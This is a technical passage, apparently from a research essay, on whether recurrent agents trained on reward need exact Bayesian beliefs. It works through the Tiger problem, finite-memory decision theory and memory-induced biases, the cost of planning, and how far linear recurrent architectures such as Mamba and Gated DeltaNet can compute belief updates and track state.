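Each sound moves the count towards the true side by $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ on average. The count ends at $k$ on the true side with probability $P_k$ and at $k$ on the wrong side otherwise, so the average number of sounds $N_k$ satisfies $0.7\,N_k = k(2P_k - 1)$. The expected result of a round is then

$$G_k = 10P_k - 100(1-P_k) - N_k.$$

If the game ends after one round, the agent should maximise $G_k$. If a new round begins whenever a door opens, it should maximise points per step, $G_k/(N_k+1)$, where the extra step is opening the door.

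| Net count at which the agent opens | Probability of the good door | Average sounds | Points in a single round | Points per step in endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.00 | −7.50 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.19 | 0.63 |

The best threshold is 3 in a single round and 2 in endless rounds. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the expected result of opening a door from 6.68 to 9.40 points, a gain of 2.72, but takes about 1.55 more sounds. In a single round, those sounds subtract 1.55 points, so the higher threshold is better. In endless rounds, each sound also delays the next round, which loses about 1.08 points per step, so the same sounds subtract about 3.24 points, more than the gain.

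The evidence and Bayes' rule are the same in both versions. But the agent playing a single round needs seven memory states, for counts from −3 to 3, while the agent playing endless rounds needs only five, because further distinctions don't help it.

The state doesn't need to contain a probability either. If the sounds were correct 80 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent, the best threshold in a single round would still be 3. After one sound from the left, a Bayesian would put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.80 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, but the optimal action after any sequence of sounds is the same in both cases. A decoder could still recover the correct belief from an agent that stored only the count, because the decoder would have learned the accuracy of the sounds from its own training data, which the agent need not have done.

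Methods of training on reward differ a good deal in how strongly they favour a belief. In a single round, the value of opening the left door is $10(1-b) - 100b = 10 - 110b$, where $b$ is the probability that the tiger is there. A Q-learning network that estimated this value correctly after every history would therefore output a linear function of the belief. A policy-gradient network only has to choose the right action.

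### What a summary has to preserve

Lambrechts notes that if a policy reading only a summary of the history is optimal, then by the definition of sufficiency that summary is sufficient for optimal control. An optimal recurrent agent therefore always has a sufficient statistic in its state, but we can't infer from this which one it has.

A more constructive account comes from Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They call a summary $z = \sigma(H)$ an information state if it has two properties for every history $H$ and action $a$:

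$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid H, a] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a], \qquad \Pr(z' \mid H, a) = \Pr(z' \mid z, a).$$

Here $R$ is the next reward and $z'$ is the next summary. The first property means that the summary predicts reward as well as the full history does, and the second that it predicts its own next value as well as the history does. An agent that plans with such a summary loses nothing. The belief is one example, but often there are smaller ones:

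- In a machine-maintenance problem, a machine wears out unseen until someone pays to inspect it. Its condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, together with the time since then, is an information state. An agent can track this pair without knowing how fast the machine wears out, whereas it would need the wear rate to calculate a belief.
- If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the average of the belief is enough. This is an exception to the rule that a single best guess loses something.
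- If the world has two parts that evolve independently given the action, and only the first affects reward, an agent that observes both can forget the second.

A summary that can be updated step by step and predicts both the reward and the next observation is always an information state. But an information state need not predict the next observation. In the last example, the first part of the world does not predict observations of the second. Subramanian and colleagues connect this to the "noisy TV" problem, where a screen produces a stream of observations with no bearing on reward. A network trained on prediction would have to remember anything that helped it forecast the screen, while one trained on reward could ignore the screen. In the experiments that Lambrechts describes, GRU networks did leave such irrelevant variables out of their states.

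Learned summaries are never exact, so Subramanian and colleagues also define an approximate information state. It comes with an estimated reward $\hat r$ and an estimated transition rule $\hat P$, which satisfy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R \mid H,a] - \hat r(z,a)\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d_{\mathfrak F}\big(\Pr(z' \mid H,a),\, \hat P(z' \mid z,a)\big) \le \delta$$

for every history and action. The distance $d_{\mathfrak F}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the averages that they give to any function in a chosen class $\mathfrak F$. If the agent plans with the estimates as though they were exact, then

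$$V(H) - V^{\hat\pi}(H) \le 2\,\frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho_{\mathfrak F}(\hat V)\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

On the left, $V(H)$ is the highest discounted reward obtainable after history $H$, and $V^{\hat\pi}(H)$ is what the agent's policy $\hat\pi$ obtains. On the right, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat V$ is the value function the agent calculates from its summary. The factor $\rho_{\mathfrak F}(\hat V)$ converts an error in the predicted distribution into an error in value. If $\mathfrak F$ contains all functions between −1 and 1, this factor is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\hat V$.

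At each step the agent can misjudge the immediate reward by up to $\varepsilon$ and the value of what comes next by up to $\gamma\rho_{\mathfrak F}(\hat V)\delta$. Summing these errors over all future steps, with discounting, gives the division by $1-\gamma$ in the bound. The factor of 2 arises because the summed error applies both to the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's estimate, and to the gap between that estimate and what its policy earns.

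This result favours cruder summaries, since a small error in the summary guarantees a small loss of reward. But the conditions are stricter than good action requires. In Tiger, the first property has to hold for the action of opening the left door, whose expected reward is $10 - 110b$, so an exact information state must determine the belief. A seven-state memory that merges every count of 3 or more on each side violates this property. Opening the favoured door is worth 9.40 points at a count of 3 and almost 10 at a count of 10, so any single estimate for the merged state is off by at least 0.30 at one of those counts. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this error alone raises the bound on lost reward to 12 points. The actual loss is zero, because an optimal agent opens a door before the count passes 3. An experimenter therefore could not conclude that a trained network acted badly just because it failed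 the conditions.

Learning from reward may not produce a good summary. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, prove that Q-learning on a recurrent state converges if the state takes finitely many values and the agent keeps exploring. How good the learned policy is depends on the state update, which the theorem takes as given. If the update sends every history to the same state, learning still converges, but the resulting policy may be far from optimal. In their experiments, performance correlated strongly with how well the network's state met the two conditions. A method with an added loss for these conditions also outperformed R2D2, a strong recurrent Q-learning method without one. Training on reward alone therefore evidently left room for improvement, although this result concerns practical training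 and not the optimum.

### Optimal use of too little memory

The Tiger agent above could have as many memory states as it wanted. With fewer, Bayesian updating can stop being the best use of them. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked this out for an agent that has to decide which of two hypotheses is true. The hypotheses have prior probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, and independent observations keep arriving from the distribution that belongs to the true one. The agent's memory has $m$ states. A fixed rule, which may involve chance, chooses the next state from the current state and the new observation, and a second rule turns the state into a guess. The lowest long-run error rate that such agents can approach is

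$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\kappa^{m-1}} - 1}{\kappa^{m-1}-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar l}{\underline{l}},$$

where $\bar l$ and $\underline l$ are the largest and smallest likelihood ratios that an observation can have. The formula holds when $\kappa^{m-1}$ is at least as large as both $\pi_0/\pi_1$ and $\pi_1/\pi_0$. With a more lopsided prior, the memory is too small to overturn it.

To apply this to Tiger, let listening be free and the tiger never move, and suppose someone asks the agent at a distant, unknown time where the tiger is. A left sound has a likelihood ratio of $0.85/0.15$ and a right sound the inverse, so $\kappa = (0.85/0.15)^2 \approx 32.1$. With equal priors the formula simplifies to

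$$P^* = \frac{1}{1 + (0.85/0.15)^{m-1}},$$

which is 15 per cent for two states, 3.0 per cent for three and 0.55 per cent for four. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would have an error rate that falls to zero.

How does an agent get close to 3.0 per cent with three states? Call them "left", "unsure" and "right". The agent moves one state towards each sound it hears, except that in an end state it often ignores a contrary sound. Its long-run error rate, if it guesses at random when unsure, depends on how often it gives way:

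| Probability of leaving an end state after a contrary sound | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 3.1% |
| 0 | 15% |

An agent that always gives way spends nearly 15 per cent of its time unsure. One that rarely gives way is almost always in an end state, and it still crosses from the wrong end to the right one 32 times as readily as it crosses back, because contrary sounds are more common at the wrong end and the agent is more likely to carry on to the other end once it leaves. If the probability of giving way is exactly zero, the agent stays forever in the end state that the first sound puts it in. The smaller the probability, the better, as long as it isn't zero, so there is no best rule. Hellman and Cover prove that usually no optimal rule exists, and that the rules that come arbitrarily close to the limit use randomisation.

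Ideally, the agent would change its mind only after a long run of contrary evidence, but it has no states left to count the run, so a rare random event determines when it changes instead.

Even the original Tiger game shows the effect if the agent has five states instead of seven. In a single round, an agent that opens a door at a count of 2 earns 3.99 points. An agent that ignores a random quarter of the confirming sounds it hears at a count of 1 earns about 4.10, because it opens the wrong door less often. With the two extra states, it could earn 5.16.

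A standard recurrent network with fixed weights updates its state deterministically, so how much of this applies to it depends on the problem. Hellman and Cover (1971) show in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states $m$ there are problems where every deterministic $m$-state memory does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised memory with two states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972) proves in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any one problem, some fixed number of extra bits is enough for a deterministic memory to beat the best randomised one, whatever the randomised memory's size. A network that chooses its actions at random and receives them as inputs can also use them as a source of randomness.

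### Biases as a by-product

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain human errors. Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, considers a decision-maker with $N$ memory states who receives signals that are correct with probability $p$. After each signal there is a small probability $\eta$ that the process ends and a decision is due. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the probability of a correct decision under the best memory rule approaches

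$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{N-1}},$$

which is one minus the Hellman–Cover error for equal priors. The rule starts in the middle state, moves one state at a time and almost never leaves the two end states. Its probability of leaving them goes to zero more slowly than $\eta$, so the decision-maker expects to change sides many times before the end. If the end states were inescapable, the exponent would be $(N-1)/2$, as though the memory were about half the size.

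Several familiar biases follow from this rule:

- *Confirmation bias.* Once in an end state, the decision-maker ignores nearly all contrary evidence, despite being far from certain.
- *Order effects.* Over short sequences the earliest signals count too much, because they determine which end state the decision-maker reaches first. Over very long ones the latest signals count too much.
- *Polarisation.* Take two people with four memory states each, one starting in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive a low signal and then two high ones. The first drops to state 1 and probably stays there, while the second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. The same evidence has left each more convinced of their initial view.
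- *Overconfidence and underconfidence.* Beliefs are typically too extreme after little evidence and too cautious after a lot.

The last bias is easy to quantify with the Tiger sounds and three states. One sound from the left takes the decision-maker to an end state, where the appropriate belief is 0.970, although a Bayesian's belief after one sound would be 0.85. After twenty sounds from the left, the Bayesian is practically certain, while the decision-maker's belief is still 0.970. Bayes' rule prescribes a log-odds shift of 1.73 for each sound, but the decision-maker's log-odds shift by twice that, 3.47, or more often not at all.

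This rule is optimal in the sense that no other rule with the same number of states earns more in expectation, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Wilson also shows that a decision-maker who knew only their current memory state would never have a reason to depart from the best rule. The belief attached to each state is Bayesian, because it is the correct probability for someone who knows that they are in that state but not how they got there. The movement between states is what departs from Bayes' rule. The version in *Econometrica*, Wilson (2014), accordingly describes its subject as a Bayesian with a finite memory, and extends the analysis to many kinds of signal. An observer who tested such an agent on short sequences would see serious errors of reasoning, but retraining the agent to remove them would lower its long-run reward.

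Some evidence suggests that trained networks behave this way. In a conference poster, *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias*, Maechler, Soni and Stocker (2026) gave recurrent networks a task they had earlier given to people. The network received a sequence of samples, judged which side of a boundary their source lay on, and then estimated the source's mean. Training penalised only errors in the estimate. Noise added to every unit at every step made memory unreliable. A network with access to its own earlier judgement learned to rely on it, which biased its estimates towards that judgement, but its error was still lower than that of an unbiased network without access. The comparison isn't quite even, because the biased network had an extra input. But nothing in the training required it to use that input, and a crude category survives noise better than a precise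 average.

Whether a memory limit matters depends on the decision. In Tiger, the agent loses reward each time it listens and eventually stops, so only a few counts are useful. In the Hellman–Cover problem, the agent can gather evidence forever without penalty, so another memory state always helps. Chatterjee and Hu (2021) study problems like Tiger and ask in which environments a finite memory can carry out the optimal Bayesian analysis. Where it can't, they find that ignoring some of the information or ignoring small differences between environments still gives satisfactory results. The second simplification is relevant to memory-based meta-learning, where a network with a limited state might use one rule for several slightly different tasks.

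### The cost of planning over beliefs

Even an agent with an exact belief still has to choose its actions. Subramanian and colleagues credit Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis with showing in 1987 that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast method for any such problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

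Planning takes more computation than updating a belief. With 1,000 hidden states, one belief update takes about a million multiplications, which is easy for a modern computer. To plan ahead, the agent has to compare plans that specify an action for now and another for each observation that might follow. Tiger has three actions and two sounds, which gives 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. Each plan's expected reward is a linear function of the belief, and the value of a belief is the highest expected reward that any plan gives for it. Algorithms use this linearity to discard plans that are never the best, and in Tiger very few remain. Subramanian and colleagues note that in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

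Even if training does the planning in advance and the network only has to apply the result, as a defender of convergence could argue, a network of moderate size may be unable to act optimally in some tasks. If every POMDP had an optimal policy that such a network could compute, one could solve the planning problem by guessing the network's weights and calculating its expected reward. Complexity theorists doubt that a procedure of this type can solve every problem in PSPACE. If they are right, some tasks have no optimal network of moderate size, however long the training.

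But this argument concerns worst cases, and the tasks people train agents on may be much easier. It also doesn't favour any particular alternative to a belief. An agent facing an intractable task might keep an accurate belief and plan badly with it, or keep a rough belief and plan further ahead.

### What a larger network changes

Using a larger network is a convincing reply to the memory argument for problems like the one Hellman and Cover studied. With the Tiger sounds, each additional state divides the lowest possible error by more than five. Ten reliable bits give 1,024 states and an error rate too small to observe, and a modern network's state holds far more than ten bits. Hellman's result on deterministic memories also supports this reply, since a fixed number of extra bits is a negligible share of a large memory. The reply is also consistent with the finding by Hennig and colleagues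 (2023) that networks trained to estimate value encoded beliefs only when they were large enough.

The reply is weaker when the belief is large. A belief over 30 yes-or-no facts that all depend on one another can require about a billion numbers, and each extra fact doubles the total. Any network that anyone could build would then face a memory limit. Planning also stays hard after moderate increases in size, at least for the worst tasks.

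The argument from Tiger still applies in full to larger networks, because it does not depend on limited memory. A larger network has room for counts beyond 3 and for exact probabilities, but storing them would not increase its reward. Of the three objections, this one best fits the expectation's own assumptions that the network is flexible and the optimisation thorough.

What does weaken it is a wider range of decisions. Suppose that after the sounds someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 point if the tiger is on the left, at a price drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The agent should buy whenever its belief $b$ exceeds the price. If it acts on an incorrect belief $\hat b$, its expected loss is

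$$\left|\int_{\hat b}^{b} (b - c)\,dc\right| = \frac{(b-\hat b)^2}{2},$$

where $c$ is the price. Every difference in belief now changes the best action at some price, so reward requires the full belief, much as prediction loss does. The pressure can be faint, however. An agent that stopped counting at 2, and so used 0.970 when the correct belief was 0.995, would lose about 0.0003 points per ticket.

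## Which belief updates an architecture can compute

A larger state gives a network more room, but the network must still combine the old state with the new input correctly. The architecture fixes the form of that combination before training starts. Some recurrent layers only multiply and add, while others apply a nonlinear function at every step. If a layer can't compute the Bayesian update, neither a better reward nor longer training will produce it. The universal approximation theorems give only limited reassurance, because they allow the network to grow with the episode length or the required accuracy, and they don't cover every kind of layer in use.

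### Turing-completeness and finite precision

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a plain recurrent network with suitable weights can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Such a network could run any program, including one that applies Bayes' rule, so its architecture does not seem to limit which belief updates it can compute.

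Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain why this doesn't apply to networks in use. The proof lets the network read its whole input and then compute for unlimited time, whereas an agent has to act after every observation. The proof also needs unlimited precision, because the network stores the machine's entire memory in the digits of its units' values. In one version, the network records a 0 by replacing a stored number $g$ with $g/4 + 1/4$, and a 32-bit number can record only about 15 such steps. Weiss and colleagues add that training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights.

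With $d$ units of $p$ bits each, a network has at most $2^{dp}$ states, so it is a finite-state machine. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves the converse, that a plain recurrent network of finite precision can simulate any finite-state machine, using one unit for each pair of machine state and input symbol. The best Tiger agent for a single round has seven memory states and hears two kinds of sound, so 14 units are enough to simulate it.

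Storing the full belief in Tiger requires a count with no upper limit. An LSTM can keep such a count in a memory cell with its input and forget gates at 1. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so its state stays within that range, and higher counts require ever finer distinctions between state values. Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit networks of both kinds to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was accurate up to $n = 256$. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once $n$ passed 38.

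The LSTM's count wasn't exact either. Its gates never quite reached 0 or 1, so it might add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b, and the difference accumulated. As with the coin counts, nothing corrects such an error while the hidden state stays fixed.

### A tiger that changes doors

Suppose that between sounds the tiger changes doors with probability $s$. A belief $b$ that it is on the left then becomes $(1-s)b + s(1-b)$ before the next sound. In terms of the odds $r = b/(1-b)$,

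$$r' = \frac{(1-s)\,r + s}{s\,r + 1 - s}.$$

The next sound multiplies or divides these odds by 5.67, as before. With $s = 0.1$, a belief of 0.970 falls to about 0.876 while the agent waits.

If the tiger stays put, the log-odds add up, so a linear recurrence is exact. If the tiger can move, larger log-odds keep a smaller fraction of their value after the wait. At $s = 0.1$, log-odds close to zero keep 80 per cent of their value, log-odds of 1.73 keep 73 per cent and log-odds of 3.47 keep 56 per cent. The belief after the wait cannot exceed 0.9, or 2.20 in log-odds, however strong it was before. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* describes the same pattern, with accumulation that leaks when beliefs are weak and saturates when they are strong, and reports that people's decisions in two tasks were consistent with it.

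Storing a different quantity does not remove the nonlinearity, because no single stored number makes both the wait and the sound linear. For example, the wait multiplies $2b - 1$ by $1 - 2s$, but the effect of a sound on $2b - 1$ is nonlinear. The wait squeezes all beliefs into the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and a linear step can do that only if the stored number has a bounded range. A sound maps the full range of beliefs onto itself and preserves their order, and the only linear step that does this on a bounded range leaves every value unchanged.

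The order of the sounds now matters as well. After a left sound and then a right one, the correct belief is 0.385. After the same sounds in reverse, it is 0.615. The table compares the exact update at $s = 0.1$ with cheaper ones, giving the belief in "left" after the last sound:

| What happens to the stored log-odds between sounds | Left, right | Long run of lefts | The same, then one right | The same, then two rights |
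|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update | 0.385 | 0.977 | 0.568 | 0.180 |
| All of it remains | 0.500 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 80 per cent remains | 0.414 | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| 53.6 per cent remains | 0.309 | 0.977 | 0.568 | 0.170 |
| One tanh unit | 0.376 | 0.974 | 0.543 | 0.169 |

A linear recurrence with a fixed multiplier cannot be accurate both for weak beliefs and after a long run of sounds from one side. With a multiplier of 80 per cent, it handles weak beliefs well but becomes far too confident after a long run from the left, and it still strongly favours the left door after two sounds from the right. With a multiplier of 53.6 per cent, it is accurate after a long run but discards weak evidence too quickly.

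An LSTM can do better because its forget gate depends on the previous state. The gate can stay near 0.8 while the belief is weak and fall to a little over 0.5 as the belief strengthens, although the network may need several units to make the gate vary with the belief in the right way.

A fully nonlinear recurrence does well with very little. The last row of the table comes from a single unit that follows

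$$h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} \pm 0.63),$$

with a plus for a left sound and a minus for a right one. The readout recovers the log-odds as $\operatorname{artanh}(h_t)/0.364$. The unit misjudges the effect of each wait by at most about 0.08 in log-odds. Each wait also shrinks any earlier error by at least a fifth, so the errors don't pile up. The saturation that prevents a tanh unit from counting is roughly what this task requires. A GRU's bounded state is no obstacle here either, since the log-odds never leave the range from −3.93 to 3.93.

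A linear recurrence can be exact after all if it stores two numbers instead of one. Let $p$ hold the probabilities of left and right without the division that makes them add up to one. Waiting and then hearing a left sound gives

$$p' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.765 & 0.085 \\ 0.015 & 0.135 \end{pmatrix} p,$$

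and the readout can do the division. For this the layer must be able to apply a different matrix for each sound, with entries off the diagonal. Many linear recurrent layers can't.

### Linear filters for hidden Markov models

Linear recurrent layers are attractive because they can process all the steps of a sequence in parallel during training. They have also done well in reinforcement learning with partial observations, which is puzzling if the belief update is nonlinear. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It starts with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state produces observations and changes with fixed probabilities, whatever the agent does.

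Their filters store one number per hidden state, the logarithm of its unnormalised probability. Collect these logits in a vector $w_k$. The exact update is

$$w_k = \ln\!\big(T e^{w_{k-1}}\big) + \ln \ell_k,$$

where $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $\ell_k$ contains the likelihood of the new observation in each state. Only the first term is nonlinear. If the hidden state moves deterministically and no two states lead to the same one, $T$ is a permutation matrix $P$, which merely reorders the entries. The first term is then $P w_{k-1}$, and a linear recurrence reproduces the logits exactly. A tiger that changed doors after every sound would be an example.

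The exact result extends to deterministic transitions that merge states, but the input encoder then has to read the last few observations and the current step number. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such an encoder is unusual and leave open how well ordinary encoders approximate it. If the agent's actions change the hidden state, each action $a$ needs its own permutation $P(a)$.

For transitions that are deterministic except for a small random part of size $\varepsilon$, they propose the filter

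$$w_k = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{k-1} + \delta \ln \ell_k,$$

shown here for the case where the deterministic part is a permutation. A small $\delta$ averages out noise in the observations, while a large one lets the filter recover faster after an unexpected jump. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, with a small enough constant, the probability that the filter's most likely state is wrong falls to zero at least as fast as $\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The exact Bayesian filter's error falls at the same rate. The proof assumes that every observation is possible in every recurring state and that no two such states produce the same pattern of observations over time.

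This guarantee covers the best guess, but an agent often also needs to know how confident to be in that guess. For a tiger that almost never moves, a long run of left sounds raises the filter's log-odds to at most 1.73, whatever the value of $\delta$. Converting this directly to a probability gives a belief of 0.85, when the correct belief is close to 1. A readout could multiply the log-odds by some factor, but the result would be a leaky sum like those in the table.

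Zhao and colleagues also tested the filter in a small game called RingWorld. The agent moves one or two steps in either direction around a ring of 12 positions and observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. It may slip or overshoot, each with probability 0.05. The agent earned the best returns when given the exact belief. When it was given the exact filter's raw logits, which contain the same information, training was slow and unstable because the logits drift downwards without limit. The linear filter, built from knowledge of the environment, stayed bounded, and the agent using it quickly learned to earn a strong return. A standard linear layer trained from scratch needed 256 units to match a learned version of the filter with 12, and both earned lower returns than the filter built by hand.

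In the paper's two-state example, the past becomes useless when the next state is completely random. A linear memory is exact at this extreme, where it can discard all past evidence, and at the deterministic extreme, where it can keep all of it. The tiger with $s = 0.1$ lies in between, where the past is useful and the exact update is nonlinear.

### Tracking a state through a sequence of changes

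Old errors fade when transitions are random but persist when they are deterministic. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping pairs of cups in full view. An agent that saw where the ball started can be certain of its position throughout, but only if it applies every swap in the right order. If the agent started with a belief spread over the cups, each swap exchanges two of the probabilities.

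Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking, where the task is to find the current state from a starting state and a sequence of updates. The simplest example is parity. A light switch starts in the off position, some inputs flip it and others leave it alone, and the network has to report whether it is on. Parity needs one bit of memory, and the order of the flips doesn't affect the answer. Swaps of cups are harder because their order matters. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking problem of this family can be converted into one about permuting five objects.

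Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, asked whether two well-known linear recurrent architectures, S4 and Mamba, can solve such problems. In a single layer, the state follows

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

S4 uses the same matrix $A$ at every step. Mamba lets $A_t$ depend on the input but keeps it diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier. Diagonal matrices commute, so their product is the same in any order, but the order of swaps can matter. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, moves a ball from position 1 to position 3. In the reverse order, the same swaps move it to position 2.

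Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them recovers some sensitivity to order, so Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal analyse the whole stack, using two classes of problem from the theory of computation. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with gates that can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the length. They prove that S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, while tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If the classes do differ, no Mamba model of fixed depth can follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, whereas a plain nonlinear recurrent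 network can do it with one layer.

The experiments used three sets of operations with 60 elements each, so size couldn't explain any difference between them. One-layer nonlinear networks learned all three at every length tested. For the two sets in which the order of operations matters, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. But one of these two sets lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the theorem doesn't explain the difficulty there. Either these architectures cover only part of $\mathsf{TC}^0$, or a solution of fixed depth exists but is hard to find by training.

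This limits the result on linear filters. A layer restricted to diagonal matrices can reproduce any one fixed permutation, because a change of coordinates (with complex numbers) makes its matrix diagonal. A single change of coordinates does this for several permutations only if they commute. The moves in RingWorld do commute, since moving one step clockwise and then two leads to the same position as moving two and then one, so the game doesn't test permutations that don't commute. If an agent's actions rearranged the world and their order mattered, diagonal layers would not be enough, at least in long episodes, though extra layers can compensate in short ones.

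### Negative eigenvalues and products of updates

A linear layer whose multipliers all lie between 0 and 1 cannot even compute parity. The natural solution is to store $+1$ for "off" and multiply by $-1$ at each flip, which requires a negative multiplier. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) recounts that Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed that allowing eigenvalues (a matrix's multipliers along the directions it only scales) in $[-1,1]$ rather than $[0,1]$ makes it possible to compute parity and compose permutations.

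The layers in question use matrices of the form $I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length one and both $\beta$ and $k$ depend on the input. Such a matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate the repair with $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which gives

$$I - \beta k k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\beta/2 & \beta/2 \\ \beta/2 & 1-\beta/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

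The matrix replaces both entries with their average when $\beta = 1$, which removes the difference between them, and swaps them when $\beta = 2$. The original design kept $\beta$ below 1, so it could not swap them.

With $\beta = 0.2$, the same matrix has entries of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the correct update to the agent's probabilities when the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1. A second matrix of this form, with $k = (0,1)$ and $\beta = 14/17$, multiplies the probability of "right" by $0.15/0.85$, as required after a left sound. A layer that applies two such updates for each sound can therefore compute the exact belief, up to a common scale factor. Applying several updates per input also helps with permutations, since every permutation of five objects is a product of at most four swaps.

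The belief is hard to maintain because multipliers between −1 and 1 can only shrink the common scale of the stored probabilities. In this example, the probabilities become too small for a 32-bit number after about 200 to 250 sounds. The exact update avoids this by dividing by the total at each step, but that division is nonlinear. Arbitrary matrices would let the layer scale the numbers back up, but *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes that this gives up the simple condition that keeps diagonal layers stable, and repeated products could then vanish or explode.

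Large language models with recurrent layers have only partly adopted these repairs. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which adds a factor to the form above that makes the whole state decay. According to the Olmo Hybrid paper of April 2026, all three keep the original range of $\beta$. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, doubles it. In a test of state tracking, a small recurrent network with the wider range stayed nearly perfect as the number of updates grew, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Olmo Hybrid also matched a comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, but comparing a hybrid with a transformer doesn't isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues.

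Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention, which looks up earlier inputs directly (Olmo Hybrid has one attention layer for every three recurrent ones). Their recurrent state doesn't have to summarise the whole past, so the argument that an optimal state must be a sufficient statistic doesn't apply to the recurrent state on its own. Other researchers are returning to nonlinear recurrence. *M$^2$RNN* (2026) proposes a nonlinear network for language modelling whose state is a matrix, and cites the limits on state tracking as a motive. However, nonlinear recurrence is much harder to run in parallel.

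Training may not find an update even if a layer can represent it. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies layers that apply products of reflections, trained on 32-step sequences and tested on sequences of up to 512 steps. It identifies the term that adds new input to the state as a "parasitic attractor" for state tracking. It counts a network as having learned a shortcut if the network is accurate at step 32 but its accuracy is below 60 per cent at step 512.

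### Can LSTMs follow a changing hidden state?

These results imply that LSTMs should have an advantage, because their update is nonlinear and their gates respond to the state. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They divide Bayesian inference into three operations: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by their content. In their account, LSTMs can perform only the first, Mamba the first two, and transformers all three.

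For the first operation, the network had to work out a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs by elimination. For the second, it had to follow a hidden Markov model with five states over 20 observations. The measure was the average gap, in bits, between the uncertainty of the network's predictions and that of the exact Bayesian ones. The third test asked for the partner of a cue seen earlier:

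| Network | Mapping | Hidden Markov model | Recall of paired items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

On the hidden Markov models, the LSTM did no better than a feedforward network. Its final layer had collapsed to almost one dimension, and a linear decoder could recover almost nothing about the correct uncertainty from it. The result held across five random starts.

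However, the experiment tested much more than belief updating. Every sequence used a new hidden Markov model, and a header gave its transition and observation probabilities. The network had to store 50 probabilities from the header and then, at each step, multiply its belief by a matrix held in its own state. In Tiger and most tasks used to train agents, the dynamics are the same in every episode, so the weights can encode them. A network can fail this harder task and still be able to filter a changing state under familiar dynamics.

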